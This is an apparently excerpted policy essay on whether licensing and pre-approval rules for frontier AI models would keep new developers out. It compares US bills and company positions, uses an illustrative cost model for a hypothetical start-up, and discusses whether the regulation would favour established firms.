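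The application process itself may deter founders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) called it complex and burdensome, and said regulators had been reluctant to grant charters to financial technology companies. Many of these companies offer financial services without becoming banks, mostly outside banking agencies' direct supervision. Strict licensing can therefore leave new firms operating beyond the reach of the officials meant to supervise them.

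The longer history shows that a licence need not stop entry. Founders opened more than 9,000 banks between 1960 and 2023, and each needed a charter. Capital requirements, the speed of the decision and the profits available afterwards seem to affect entry more than the licence itself.

### Audits under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Disclosure backed by an audit can also burden small companies, even though they don't need permission to operate. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal controls every year, and an outside auditor to examine them. Internal controls are the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in a company's accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. A company with serious weaknesses in its controls must disclose them, but it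 can stay in business and its shares can keep trading.

Much of the cost is fixed, because even a small company needs to document its procedures and pay an auditor to test them. If this work cost $1 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.01% at one with $10 billion. A small company could avoid the expense by staying private, but then it could not raise money on the stock market. The spending does give investors more reliable accounts, which may make them more willing to back a company they do not know.

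Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's examination of controls for the smallest public companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them from it permanently. Their managers must still assess the controls. In 2012 Congress also gave many newly listed companies up to five years before they need the auditor's examination. These exemptions show that lawmakers came to think the audit was too costly for small firms. They are weaker evidence than a measured fall in new listings would be, because small companies had an incentive to exaggerate the burden.

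Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made growing into a public company more expensive. Unlike bank charter or drug approval requirements, it did not stop anyone from starting a business or selling a product. The audits in Illinois's AI law and the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect if they apply only above a certain size.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

All these industries have high fixed costs, and frontier developers would face them too. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. As with bank charters, the application fee would probably matter much less than the money a company needed for secure facilities and safety staff before it could apply.

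Frontier models also face uncertain tests, and in this respect they resemble medical devices more than drugs. Officials have no agreed test for loss of control, so early applicants would have to find out what evidence satisfied the regulator. The leading companies would often apply first and do much of this work. Newcomers could then benefit from what the regulator had learned, but only if it published its criteria. Under a secret framework like the one the White House adopted in August 2026, each new company might have to repeat the process.

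AI models, however, go out of date much faster than medicines or devices. A delay of 7.2 months is about 16% of the 3.8 years that a pioneering device typically had without an approved competitor. For a frontier model, the same delay could last as long as its entire lead over competitors. Guidance would also need to appear much sooner than the six years it took for coated stents, or the models it described would no longer be on sale.

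The small number of frontier developers makes the statistical evidence harder to apply. Carpenter and colleagues looked for patterns across 1,080 drugs, and Adams and Gramlich across decades of new banks, but Khan counted only about five frontier laboratories. Losing one new bank hardly affects competition nationwide, while a sixth frontier developer could change prices for everyone. The regulator would also know the existing five very well, which could give them a larger advantage over newcomers than familiar drug companies have.

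Finally, people can copy an AI model's weights. In Carpenter's model, a regulator delays approval because it cannot easily reverse the decision. Publishing weights is the hardest kind of release to reverse, so a cautious regulator would have reason to review open-weight models longest. This would hurt newcomers that rely on open release to attract users. Copying also makes entry cheaper, because a start-up can adapt another company's published model instead of paying to train its own. The start-up would lose much of that saving if the law required a new approval for every substantial modification.

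## Which requirements keep new developers out

Disclosure laws and approval laws both require a new AI developer to pay for documents, tests and audits. Under an approval law, the developer may also lose money while it waits for permission to sell its model, and an official may refuse permission after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on development.

The table compares the main American laws and bills. Few compliance costs have been measured, so the entries for fixed cost are judgements based on the work each rule requires.

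| Instrument | Who it covers | Fixed cost | Possible delay | Risk of refusal | Official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, lower tier | Developers above 10^26 operations | Low | None | None | Little |
| SB 53, upper tier | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Moderate | None | None | Little, beyond deciding whom to sue |
| Illinois audit | Large frontier developers | Moderate | None | None | Little |
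| S. 2938 testing | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10^26 operations | Moderate to high | None for a company that cooperates, unless the tests must finish first | None | Wide, over what to request |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | High | None directly | An assessor may turn the company away | Moderate, through rules for assessors |
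| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Every frontier developer | Low until an order arrives | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Only in an emergency | Wide, but with written findings |
| Senate bill on early access | Developers of covered models | Moderate | 45 days | None | Little |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers of the most advanced models | High | Until the tests finish | Yes | Wide |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | High | Until approval | Yes | Wide |
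| Ban Superintelligence Act | Anyone working on AI that the new department calls advanced | Very high | A pause, then the wait for a permit | Yes | Widest |

The most expensive audit in the table applies only to companies that could easily pay for it. S. 2938 could apply to a start-up with a dozen employees that adapts someone else's large model, even though the bill looks milder.

### A simple model of the cost

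A formula helps to show which of these features matters most. The expected cost of a rule to a new developer, meaning the average over many similar attempts, is roughly

C = F + d × b + (1 − p) × K

Here F is the cost of compliance, d is the delay in months, and b is the company's monthly cost of waiting, including salaries, computer leases and lost sales. The chance of approval is p, and K is the development spending the company loses if the regulator refuses.

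Suppose Alder has spent $500 million developing its first model, and each month of waiting costs it $40 million. All figures in this example are invented.

| Rule | Compliance | Waiting | Risk of refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $2 million | None | None | $2 million |
| 45-day test without a veto | $5 million | $60 million | None | $65 million |
| Six-month approval with a 90% chance of success | $20 million | $240 million | $50 million | $310 million |

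Approval costs Alder more than 150 times as much as disclosure. Waiting accounts for over three-quarters of the approval cost, and paperwork for only 6%. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argued that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. That is true of Alder's paperwork, which costs 4% as much as its development spending, but the six-month wait costs 48% as much.

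A cost keeps a company out only if it exceeds the profit the company expects to make. If Alder expected to earn $200 million after recovering its development spending, it would still enter the market under the disclosure rule or the 45-day test, but not under six-month approval. If it knew about the approval requirement in advance, it would never start building the model.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some changes to the approval case show.

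| Change to the six-month approval | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $310 million |
| The compliance cost doubles to $40 million | $330 million |
| The chance of approval falls to 50% | $510 million |
| The regulator decides in two months | $150 million |
| Waiting costs $10 million a month | $130 million |
| The regulator refuses before training, when Alder has spent only $100 million | $270 million |

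The last change favours early review, because a refusal before training wastes less money than one afterwards. Early review may also cause less delay. Belfield points out that companies already spend a long time planning a frontier training run and assessing its risks, so sharing that work with the government would add little extra work. In the formula, d counts only the extra time, so a three-month review that runs alongside three months of planning adds nothing to d. A regulator that asked for changes at the end of the review would still delay the project.

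With a halt power, a company loses money to a delay only if it receives an order. Suppose there is a 2% chance that officials wrongly stop Alder's model for 135 days, the combined length of a provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act. The stoppage would cost $180 million, so the expected cost is $3.6 million, or under $6 million with the cost of disclosure added.

That estimate assumes that officials use the power rarely and openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, but also takes seriously the risk that officials will abuse the threat of an order. A company that delays its model by three months to avoid an order loses $120 million, and no official has to give a reason. Mowshowitz also wants companies to be able to challenge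 a formal order in court quickly, which would make such threats less frightening.

The formula makes several other simplifications. It assumes that a refusal is final. If Alder could fix the problem and win approval three months later, a 10% chance of refusal would cost it an average of $12 million instead of $50 million. The formula also leaves out the profit Alder expected to make, which a final refusal would add to its losses. Finally, it covers only one release. SB 53 requires reports for both new and substantially modified models, according to the National Law Review. Filing four such reports a year would be inconvenient, but a company couldn't get four approvals a year if each took six months and it could handle only one at a time.

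An average also leaves out the risk of running out of money. Alder needs $260 million to pay for compliance and the wait even if everything goes well. If the regulator finally refuses, the total loss is $760 million. A start-up's investors may decide not to take that risk.

### Why an established company may lose less, or more

An established company can usually keep selling an older model while a new one is delayed. Suppose the older model brings in $2 billion a month and the new one would increase this by 1%. Each month of delay then costs the company $20 million, half of what it costs Alder. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling GPT-5.5 during the short delay to GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

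But if the new model would increase revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost the established company $200 million. A six-month review would cost it $1.2 billion, five times as much as Alder's wait. Large companies therefore don't always lose less from pre-approval, because they have more sales to lose and may release new models more often.

But the established company can survive its larger loss more easily, because it still collects $12 billion from its older model during the six months, while Alder collects nothing. The size of the loss also depends on competitors. If every company's next model is waiting in the same queue, customers have no better model to switch to, and the older model keeps most of its sales. If a rival's model is approved first, customers may leave and not return. The order in which officials review applications could therefore matter as much as the average length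 of a review.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps in cost

Most new AI companies would pay none of these costs, even under the strictest approval law, because they train small models or adapt existing ones and the laws mainly cover developers above a threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it added a revenue test to SB 53 to protect small start-ups.

If the six-month approval rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company near that threshold would face a sudden jump in cost. Alder would owe nothing if it stopped at 99% of the threshold, but going to 101% would bring an expected cost of $310 million, even though the extra computing might cost less than $3 million. Alder would cross the threshold only if it expected the extra training to be worth more than $310 million. It might instead spend on better data or algorithms and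 stay below the threshold for as long as it could.

A jump in disclosure duties deters companies much less. Suppose SB 53's heavier duties cost $5 million a year, another invented figure. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend about 1% of it on compliance, which gives it little reason to turn customers away. Companies can also anticipate the jump more easily, because they can watch their revenue grow for years.

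A company might cross a compute threshold by accident, because later training counts too. Under SB 53, this includes reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good answers), according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a company trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later used another 6 × 10^24 to improve it, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, just over SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The company would then have to publish a report. Under an approval law that counted operations the same way, it would need permission to update a product its customers already used.

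The duties above a threshold may change before a growing company reaches it. In November 2026 California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A start-up that expects to pass $500 million in revenue in 2029 cannot assume that the law will still require only disclosure.

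Lawmakers could add requirements in several small steps instead of one large jump. A developer might register at 10^25 operations, undergo a standard test at 10^26 and need approval only if the test found a dangerous ability. The steps would give the company time to hire specialists and learn what the regulator expects. A grace period for companies that have just crossed a threshold would also help, but it suits audits and reports better than approval, because a model can cause a disaster during that time.

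### What it already costs to reach the frontier

The cost of computing already keeps most companies out of the frontier AI market, so a licensing requirement can exclude only the rest. Developers rarely publish what they spent on a particular model, but a training run of 10^26 operations gives a rough estimate. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second might manage 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

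| Training compute | Approximate cost of the run |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $14 million |
| 10^26 operations | $140 million |
| 10^27 operations | $1.4 billion |

These estimates would fall if newer chips did more computation for the same rent. They leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the computers needed to serve customers, so the full cost of entry is much higher.

In 2024, Belfield forecast that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions, and that by 2030 the largest might need hundreds of billions in investment. No start-up could raise that much, so rules for frontier training would in practice apply only to the largest technology companies and their partners. But he warned that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers found significantly better algorithms.

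On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed the models used far more. Kaplan attributed the low number of operations to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

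If the compute for a frontier model's final training run can cost less than $140 million, more companies can hope to build one. A competitor would still need to discover or copy Anthropic's methods, which may be harder than renting the chips. But as development gets cheaper, regulation makes up a larger share of the cost of entry. If Alder's development spending fell from $500 million to $100 million and nothing else in the example changed, six-month approval would cost $270 million, almost three times as much as building the model. If the cost of waiting also fell by 80%, approval would still cost $78 million.

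### When 10^26 no longer marks the frontier

Kaplan's disclosure creates a serious problem for SB 53, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, which all use the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic may not have to send California a report on a Claude model that is among the most capable in the world, though it can publish one voluntarily. A newcomer that matched such a model with the same compute would not count as a frontier developer. That would help competition, but it would be bad for safety because the state would learn nothing about a model as dangerous as those the law was written for.

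Anthropic is probably still subject to the law. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the company's figure includes training after the initial run, so it can't be dismissed as a partial count. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but its duties to report on individual models would still depend on each model's compute.

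The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold, and Anthropic's draft bill would set it at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected on 30 November that this would burden smaller developers with costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The same report put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. In October, Sacks had predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

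Sacks is right that a training run of 10^25 operations, at perhaps $14 million, is within reach of many start-ups. Requiring approval at that level, with no exemption for small companies, could cost them many times more than the run. But the draft bill also has a $500 million revenue test, which would exempt nearly all of them. And Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest that several frontier models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold.

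Another possibility is to measure what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied, according to Faisal, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that includes a capability index and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

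A capability threshold is a problem for new developers because nobody knows a model's score until the model exists. Alder could raise $500 million for a model it thought was exempt and then find that it needed approval. When California's officials recommend changes to SB 53, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires them to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* says they must also try to keep the definition focused on developers who are "themselves at the frontier".

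No single measure meets all of these aims. A developer can forecast its compute, but outsiders evidently cannot estimate it well. Outsiders can test a model's abilities once it is on sale, but that is too late to help the developer plan. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's thresholds for keeping the law clear and narrow, but accepts that the definition of a frontier model needs improvement. A sensible compromise would use a low compute threshold to trigger a short, free test, and impose heavier duties only on models that showed dangerous abilities. If the test took two weeks and cost Alder $1 million, its expected cost would be about $21 million, and the company would know before training that it had to take the test.

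### Developers who publish their weights

Open-weight developers cannot recall a released model, so a cautious regulator may make them wait longest. They may also find it harder to get approval. A company that sells access to a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and improve its safeguards later. Anyone with the weights can remove many safeguards by training the model further, so a careful official would test what the model can do without them. If these concerns increased Alder's wait to nine months and reduced its chance of approval to 70%, the expected cost would rise from $310 million to $530 million. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how a rule could push developers towards closed models without mentioning open weights.

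A requirement to be able to shut models down could have the same effect. If the law made Alder responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers, Alder could not lawfully publish the weights of any covered model. Lawmakers who want to keep open release possible would have to limit the duty to systems the developer controls.

The extra caution has a safety benefit, because a mistake with open weights is permanent. But it would also affect companies that never train a large model. A hospital software firm that adapts an open-weight model depends on someone else to publish it. If approval requirements made open release rare, the firm would have to buy access from a closed developer, on that developer's terms, or train its own model.

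A staged release could reduce the conflict. Alder might sell monitored, closed access first and publish the weights several months later if no serious problem appeared. It would earn money in the meantime, and officials would have evidence from real use before the weights were released irreversibly. This would help less with a danger such as biological weapons, where months without an incident reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do.

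### Ways to lower the barrier

Waiting accounts for most of the cost of approval in the example, so a deadline would help Alder most. If silence after 60 days counted as approval, the expected cost would fall from $310 million to $150 million. Officials might respond by refusing any application they had not finished reviewing, but even if the chance of approval fell to 80%, the cost would be $200 million. More seriously, an overworked regulator could let a dangerous model through by accident. The law could instead allow a limited release after 60 days, with Alder selling closed access to a restricted group of customers while the review continued. If this halved the cost of each further month, a six-month review would cost Alder $230 million in total, and the regulator could still refuse approval.

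Published criteria would shorten the wait without forcing a decision. If guidance cut Alder's review by 40%, about as much as approval times fell for nine kinds of medical device, it would save $96 million. Alder could also run the tests itself during training and abandon or repair a failing model before spending the full $500 million. Officials could publish the dangers they test for and the pass marks, but they should keep the exact questions secret because a developer could train a model to answer them.

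Fee relief would help much less in this example. Even if the government paid all of Alder's compliance costs, Alder would save only $20 million out of $310 million. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first new drug, but the company must still pay for years of trials. Help with costs is more useful under an audit or disclosure law, where compliance work is the main expense. Free government testing would be worth more than a fee waiver if the queue were short.

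A law that exempted models already on sale would create another barrier by giving established companies an advantage over new developers. To avoid this, officials could review existing models to the same standard as new ones, on a published schedule. Until they finished, Alder could release a model that was no more dangerous than those on sale when the law took effect. Officials would compare every applicant's model with those original models, rather than with the latest approved one, so that small increases in danger would not add up.

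First-time applicants could also go to the front of the queue. This would cost the regulator almost nothing, and established companies would still have older models to sell while they waited. They would object, with some justification, that their own delays could cost more in total than those of newcomers, so the priority should probably end after a company's first approval.

These measures would help most in combination. Suppose the regulator must decide within two months, clear criteria raise Alder's chance of approval to 95%, and free testing halves its compliance cost to $10 million. Alder's expected cost then falls to $115 million, little more than a third of the original figure. That would no longer deter a company hoping for a $200 million profit, but it is still $50 million more than the expected cost of the 45-day test. Half of that difference comes from the remaining 5% chance of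 refusal, which deadlines and subsidies can't eliminate because the system is meant to stop some models.

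## Whether licensing pulls up the ladder

Critics of licensing accuse leading AI companies of pulling up the ladder, meaning that they back rules that stop others from following them into the market. Sam Altman's request for licences in May 2023 drew this accusation within days. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the idea "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". The critics' argument has four premises:

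1. Leading developers asked for licensing.
2. Licensing costs new companies more than established ones.
3. Established companies have the expertise and political access to shape the test that applicants must pass.
4. The gain in safety does not justify the lost competition.

The second and third premises could be true even if every company that asked for a licence meant well. Critics also need the fourth premise, because a rule can favour established companies and still be worth having.

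### What the critics wrote

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, thought it was easy for Altman to support licensing when OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it. It argued that a small start-up would have no reason to grow past the size at which the rules began to apply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, has different politics but reached a similar conclusion. Its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicted that a commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, such as automated decisions about jobs and housing.

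The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that governments could enforce licensing. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they wrote that lobbying for it "can be seen as regulatory capture". They expected successful lobbying to give AI companies even more power in later debates, because the companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who knew too little about the technology.

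*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied to the case for licensing that Anderljung and colleagues had just published. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected that a newcomer would have to apply for permission before building a model as good as the best ones, and that an undemocratic board would have "the final say in who has access to build the most powerful technology". He also thought the harm would grow over time, because a company with full access to a powerful model can use it to build the next one, so a rival that misses one generation falls further behind.

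### Why critics single out licensing

A licence directly controls who can enter the market, which is the power Stigler thought industries wanted most. Under a disclosure duty, anyone who pays the cost of complying can enter, so the duty can't fix the number of competitors.

Licensing also depends more on officials' judgement. They have to decide whether a company is safe enough, whereas disputes under a disclosure law are usually about whether a document contains what the law requires. A competitor can try to influence that safety decision without getting the law changed. Americans for Prosperity also worried about political favouritism, and asked whether officials would license a chatbot from TUSK, a conservative search engine. An official who disliked TUSK's politics could find reasons to delay a licence, but could do little under a disclosure law if TUSK's paperwork was in order.

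Finally, the companies that a licence deters are hard to see. Suppose six groups of engineers would each have founded a frontier laboratory, but four of them do something else because they expect a long review. Those four companies never have customers, employees or lawyers to complain on their behalf, while the two that enter can tell Congress that the system is workable. If officials approve a dangerous model, it will make the news, so they have more reason to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal.

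This makes the accusation hard to prove or refute. Peltzman could estimate how many medicines were missing after 1962 because dozens had normally reached the market each year. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so there is no comparable trend. Critics can make a stronger case about companies that apply and fail, because those companies exist and can describe what happened.

### Where the leading developers stand

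The claim that leading developers wanted licensing in 2023 was true of OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman's message shortly after the hearing. Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them. IBM opposed a general licence in its testimony.

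By late 2026 the companies' positions had diverged. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that their most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development. The table combines the paper's findings with proposals the companies published up to 8 December.

| Company | What it supports before a release | Could officials block the release? |
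|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing by outside evaluators | Yes, though its October draft bill would require a court order |
| OpenAI | Compulsory evaluation | Its June blueprint said no; its later proposals are unclear |
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body | No general power to block |
| Microsoft | Compulsory government testing of the most advanced models | Yes |
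| Meta | Sharing partly trained models and technical staff with the government | No |

Anthropic's public position has become stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the dangers were still vague, but that AI now needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November he suggested giving government the authority to block training as well as releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would most affect companies whose models are already good enough to help with that development, so it would probably slow the leaders more than their challengers.

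OpenAI's position is less clear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". The word "gates" suggests that a model could not be released until it passed. But Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI as the central testing body and did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

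Google's proposed body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, would operate under government supervision. Developers would certify to it that a significantly more capable model was ready for release, and officials would have no general power to refuse release. Meta rejects review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

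Microsoft no longer puts a licence at the centre of its plan. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, calls for mandatory government testing before release "at the true frontier". It also calls on Congress to create powers in advance to deal with worse dangers, including limits on access to computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that by mid-2027 officials would be able to halt frontier releases.

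Open-weight developers, who have more to lose from pre-approval, don't share a position. Google joined a statement endorsing open-weight models in July 2026, though its best-known models are closed. Pielemeier and colleagues also note that some competitors have pushed back against the leading companies' calls for regulation. They link to an essay by the Canadian developer Cohere on who gets to define the rules for AI.

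The first premise therefore no longer describes the whole industry. None of the five companies' latest proposals centres on a developer licence like the one in the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Two would let government block a model, and the other three either oppose that power or are unclear about it. If pre-approval were an obvious way to shut out competitors, more of the companies would probably ask for it.

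One explanation is that established companies have learned what it is like to need permission. Stigler's theory applies best when an industry can influence its regulator, but in June 2026 officials delayed the two leading developers' products. Hashim attributes Anthropic's October draft to this experience, describing the company as focused on protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic meant the draft for members of Congress rather than the public, so it may be better evidence than an essay of what the company would accept in practice. The draft suggests that Anthropic wanted weaker controls on itself more than high barriers for others.

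Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's safety concerns are sincere. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. A delay like that costs Anthropic money and gives competitors time to catch up, though it doesn't prove that every rule Anthropic supports is fair.

### Small companies and serious challengers

Waiting and the risk of refusal can burden a newcomer far more than paperwork, as the earlier comparison of instruments showed, but most public arguments are about paperwork. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks objected on 30 November to the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, calling the plan regulatory capture and saying it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

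Lawmakers can largely answer that objection with an exemption. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt. Because the revenue threshold counts only income from AI, a bank that earned $20 billion from lending and trained a model for its own staff would also be exempt, unless its AI research budget passed $1 billion.

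The exemption would do less for the companies that established developers have most reason to fear. Suppose Alder has raised $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has not yet sold anything. It would be a covered developer under Anthropic's framework. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million would be manageable, adding less than 2% to its yearly spending. A six-month wait for approval would still hurt it badly, so a quick decision would help Alder much more than an exemption designed for firms a tenth of its size.

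This is also a reason to doubt that companies concede much when they support exemptions. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should be lighter for smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. That is good policy, but Anthropic gives up little by supporting it, since those companies are mostly its customers or sell cheaper products. A company that wanted to keep out serious challengers could support the same exemption.

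If Congress raised the thresholds enough to exempt Alder too, it would recreate SB 53's gap for rich laboratories with few sales. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise with few safeguards. Americans for Prosperity's warning that companies would stop growing to stay below a threshold seems less serious here. A developer that refused to spend more than $1 billion a year would probably struggle to keep up with the leaders and lose more than it saved.

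The second premise therefore holds for pre-approval with a long wait, but it is much weaker for a quick test or a rule that exempts small companies.

### Who would shape the test

Established companies have the access that critics describe. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the White House showed its draft framework to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before other developers saw it. Some involvement is hard to avoid, because these companies know more than anyone about how their models fail. Microsoft wants governments to use industry's expertise "from the start" but keep authority over the requirements.

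Companies can use such influence to keep out newcomers, which pulls up the ladder, or to weaken the rules for everyone. Suppose a regulator is deciding how developers must test whether their models help with biological weapons. One company could restrict entry by persuading the regulator to accept results only from a secure laboratory that costs $200 million to build, even though a rented one would be just as safe. Another could persuade it to set the pass mark so low that every current model passes. Newcomers would benefit from the weaker rule along with the rest of the industry, but the public would be less safe.

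Most of the evidence from AI so far is of proposed rules being made less demanding. California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum fine after opponents objected. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 suggested licensing evaluators, but the draft bill the company showed to Congress four months later let evaluators certify themselves. These changes are evidence that companies influence legislation, but poor evidence that they use it to exclude rivals.

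A regulator could also have both problems at once. It might demand thousands of pages of documents without limiting how dangerous a model may be. Established companies would pass easily because they employ people to write such documents, while a newcomer would spend months catching up. This would reduce competition and add hardly any safety.

Anthropic's framework lists several safeguards, which address different parts of the problem:

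- Evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings and other ties to developers, and might have to wait before taking a job with one.
- A common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none depended on a single client.
- Government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.
- Officials would have to hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard, and a developer could ask a court for a quick review.

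Assigning evaluators at random would mainly keep evaluations from becoming weaker. If one of five evaluators is too lenient, a developer that chooses its own will always choose that one, but random assignment would produce that match only a fifth of the time. Equal standards and court review would help newcomers more, because they make it harder to treat an unfamiliar company worse than a familiar one.

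The framework also lets lawmakers bar officials from acting on their own assessment of risk. The agency could then act only if a developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect a newcomer from an official who simply disliked it, but it would also give evaluators more power and so increase the incentive to influence them.

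None of these measures would remove the advantage of familiarity that Carpenter found in drug approval. Free meetings before an application, or tests that developers could run themselves, would reduce that advantage more than conflict-of-interest rules would. So the third premise is plausible, but it supports designing the test carefully as much as it supports having no test.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

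In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere and self-interested groups can end up supporting the same law without meeting or even liking each other. His example was the American ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to help the politicians because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day.

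In the AI debate, the Baptists are the researchers and advocates who fear catastrophe, and the potential bootleggers are developers who would face fewer competitors under licensing. A company can be both. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's proposals cannot be separated entirely from its commercial interests, because the company needs to show investors that it leads on safety and to strengthen its position in a crowded market. Anthropic could have these interests and also believe that its models are dangerous.

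Yandle's model does not imply that such laws are bad. If a ban on Sunday alcohol sales reduces drunken violence, it does so no matter who paid for the campaign. A drug company may support strict factory inspections because they will hurt a careless competitor, but patients will still get cleaner medicines. A sponsor's motive is a good reason to check a law closely, but it doesn't show whether the law works.

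The motive does help show where to look. The Sunday laws restricted selling alcohol rather than drinking it, which suited the bootleggers. American pollution law offers a more costly example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. Environmental groups wanted less pollution, while producers of dirtier eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. The rule reduced pollution, but it discouraged power companies from doing so more cheaply by burning cleaner coal.

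A reader of an AI bill can therefore look for provisions that help established companies without making anyone safer. A permanent exemption for models already on sale, a limit on the number of licences or a secret pass mark would be suspicious. A company's opposition to rules that would mainly constrain the leading companies, such as limits on internal use or liability for accidents, would be suspicious too. Anthropic's June framework does fairly well by this standard, because fines would rise with a company's global revenue and the same test would apply to any covered model of equal capability. The October draft does worse, mainly because it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

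### Whether the safety gain is worth it

The critics also argued that licensing would fail to achieve its own aims. Kapoor and Narayanan said that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that training costs were falling too quickly for anyone to enforce it. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for two months. They concluded that licensing the largest models would at most "buy a few years of time".

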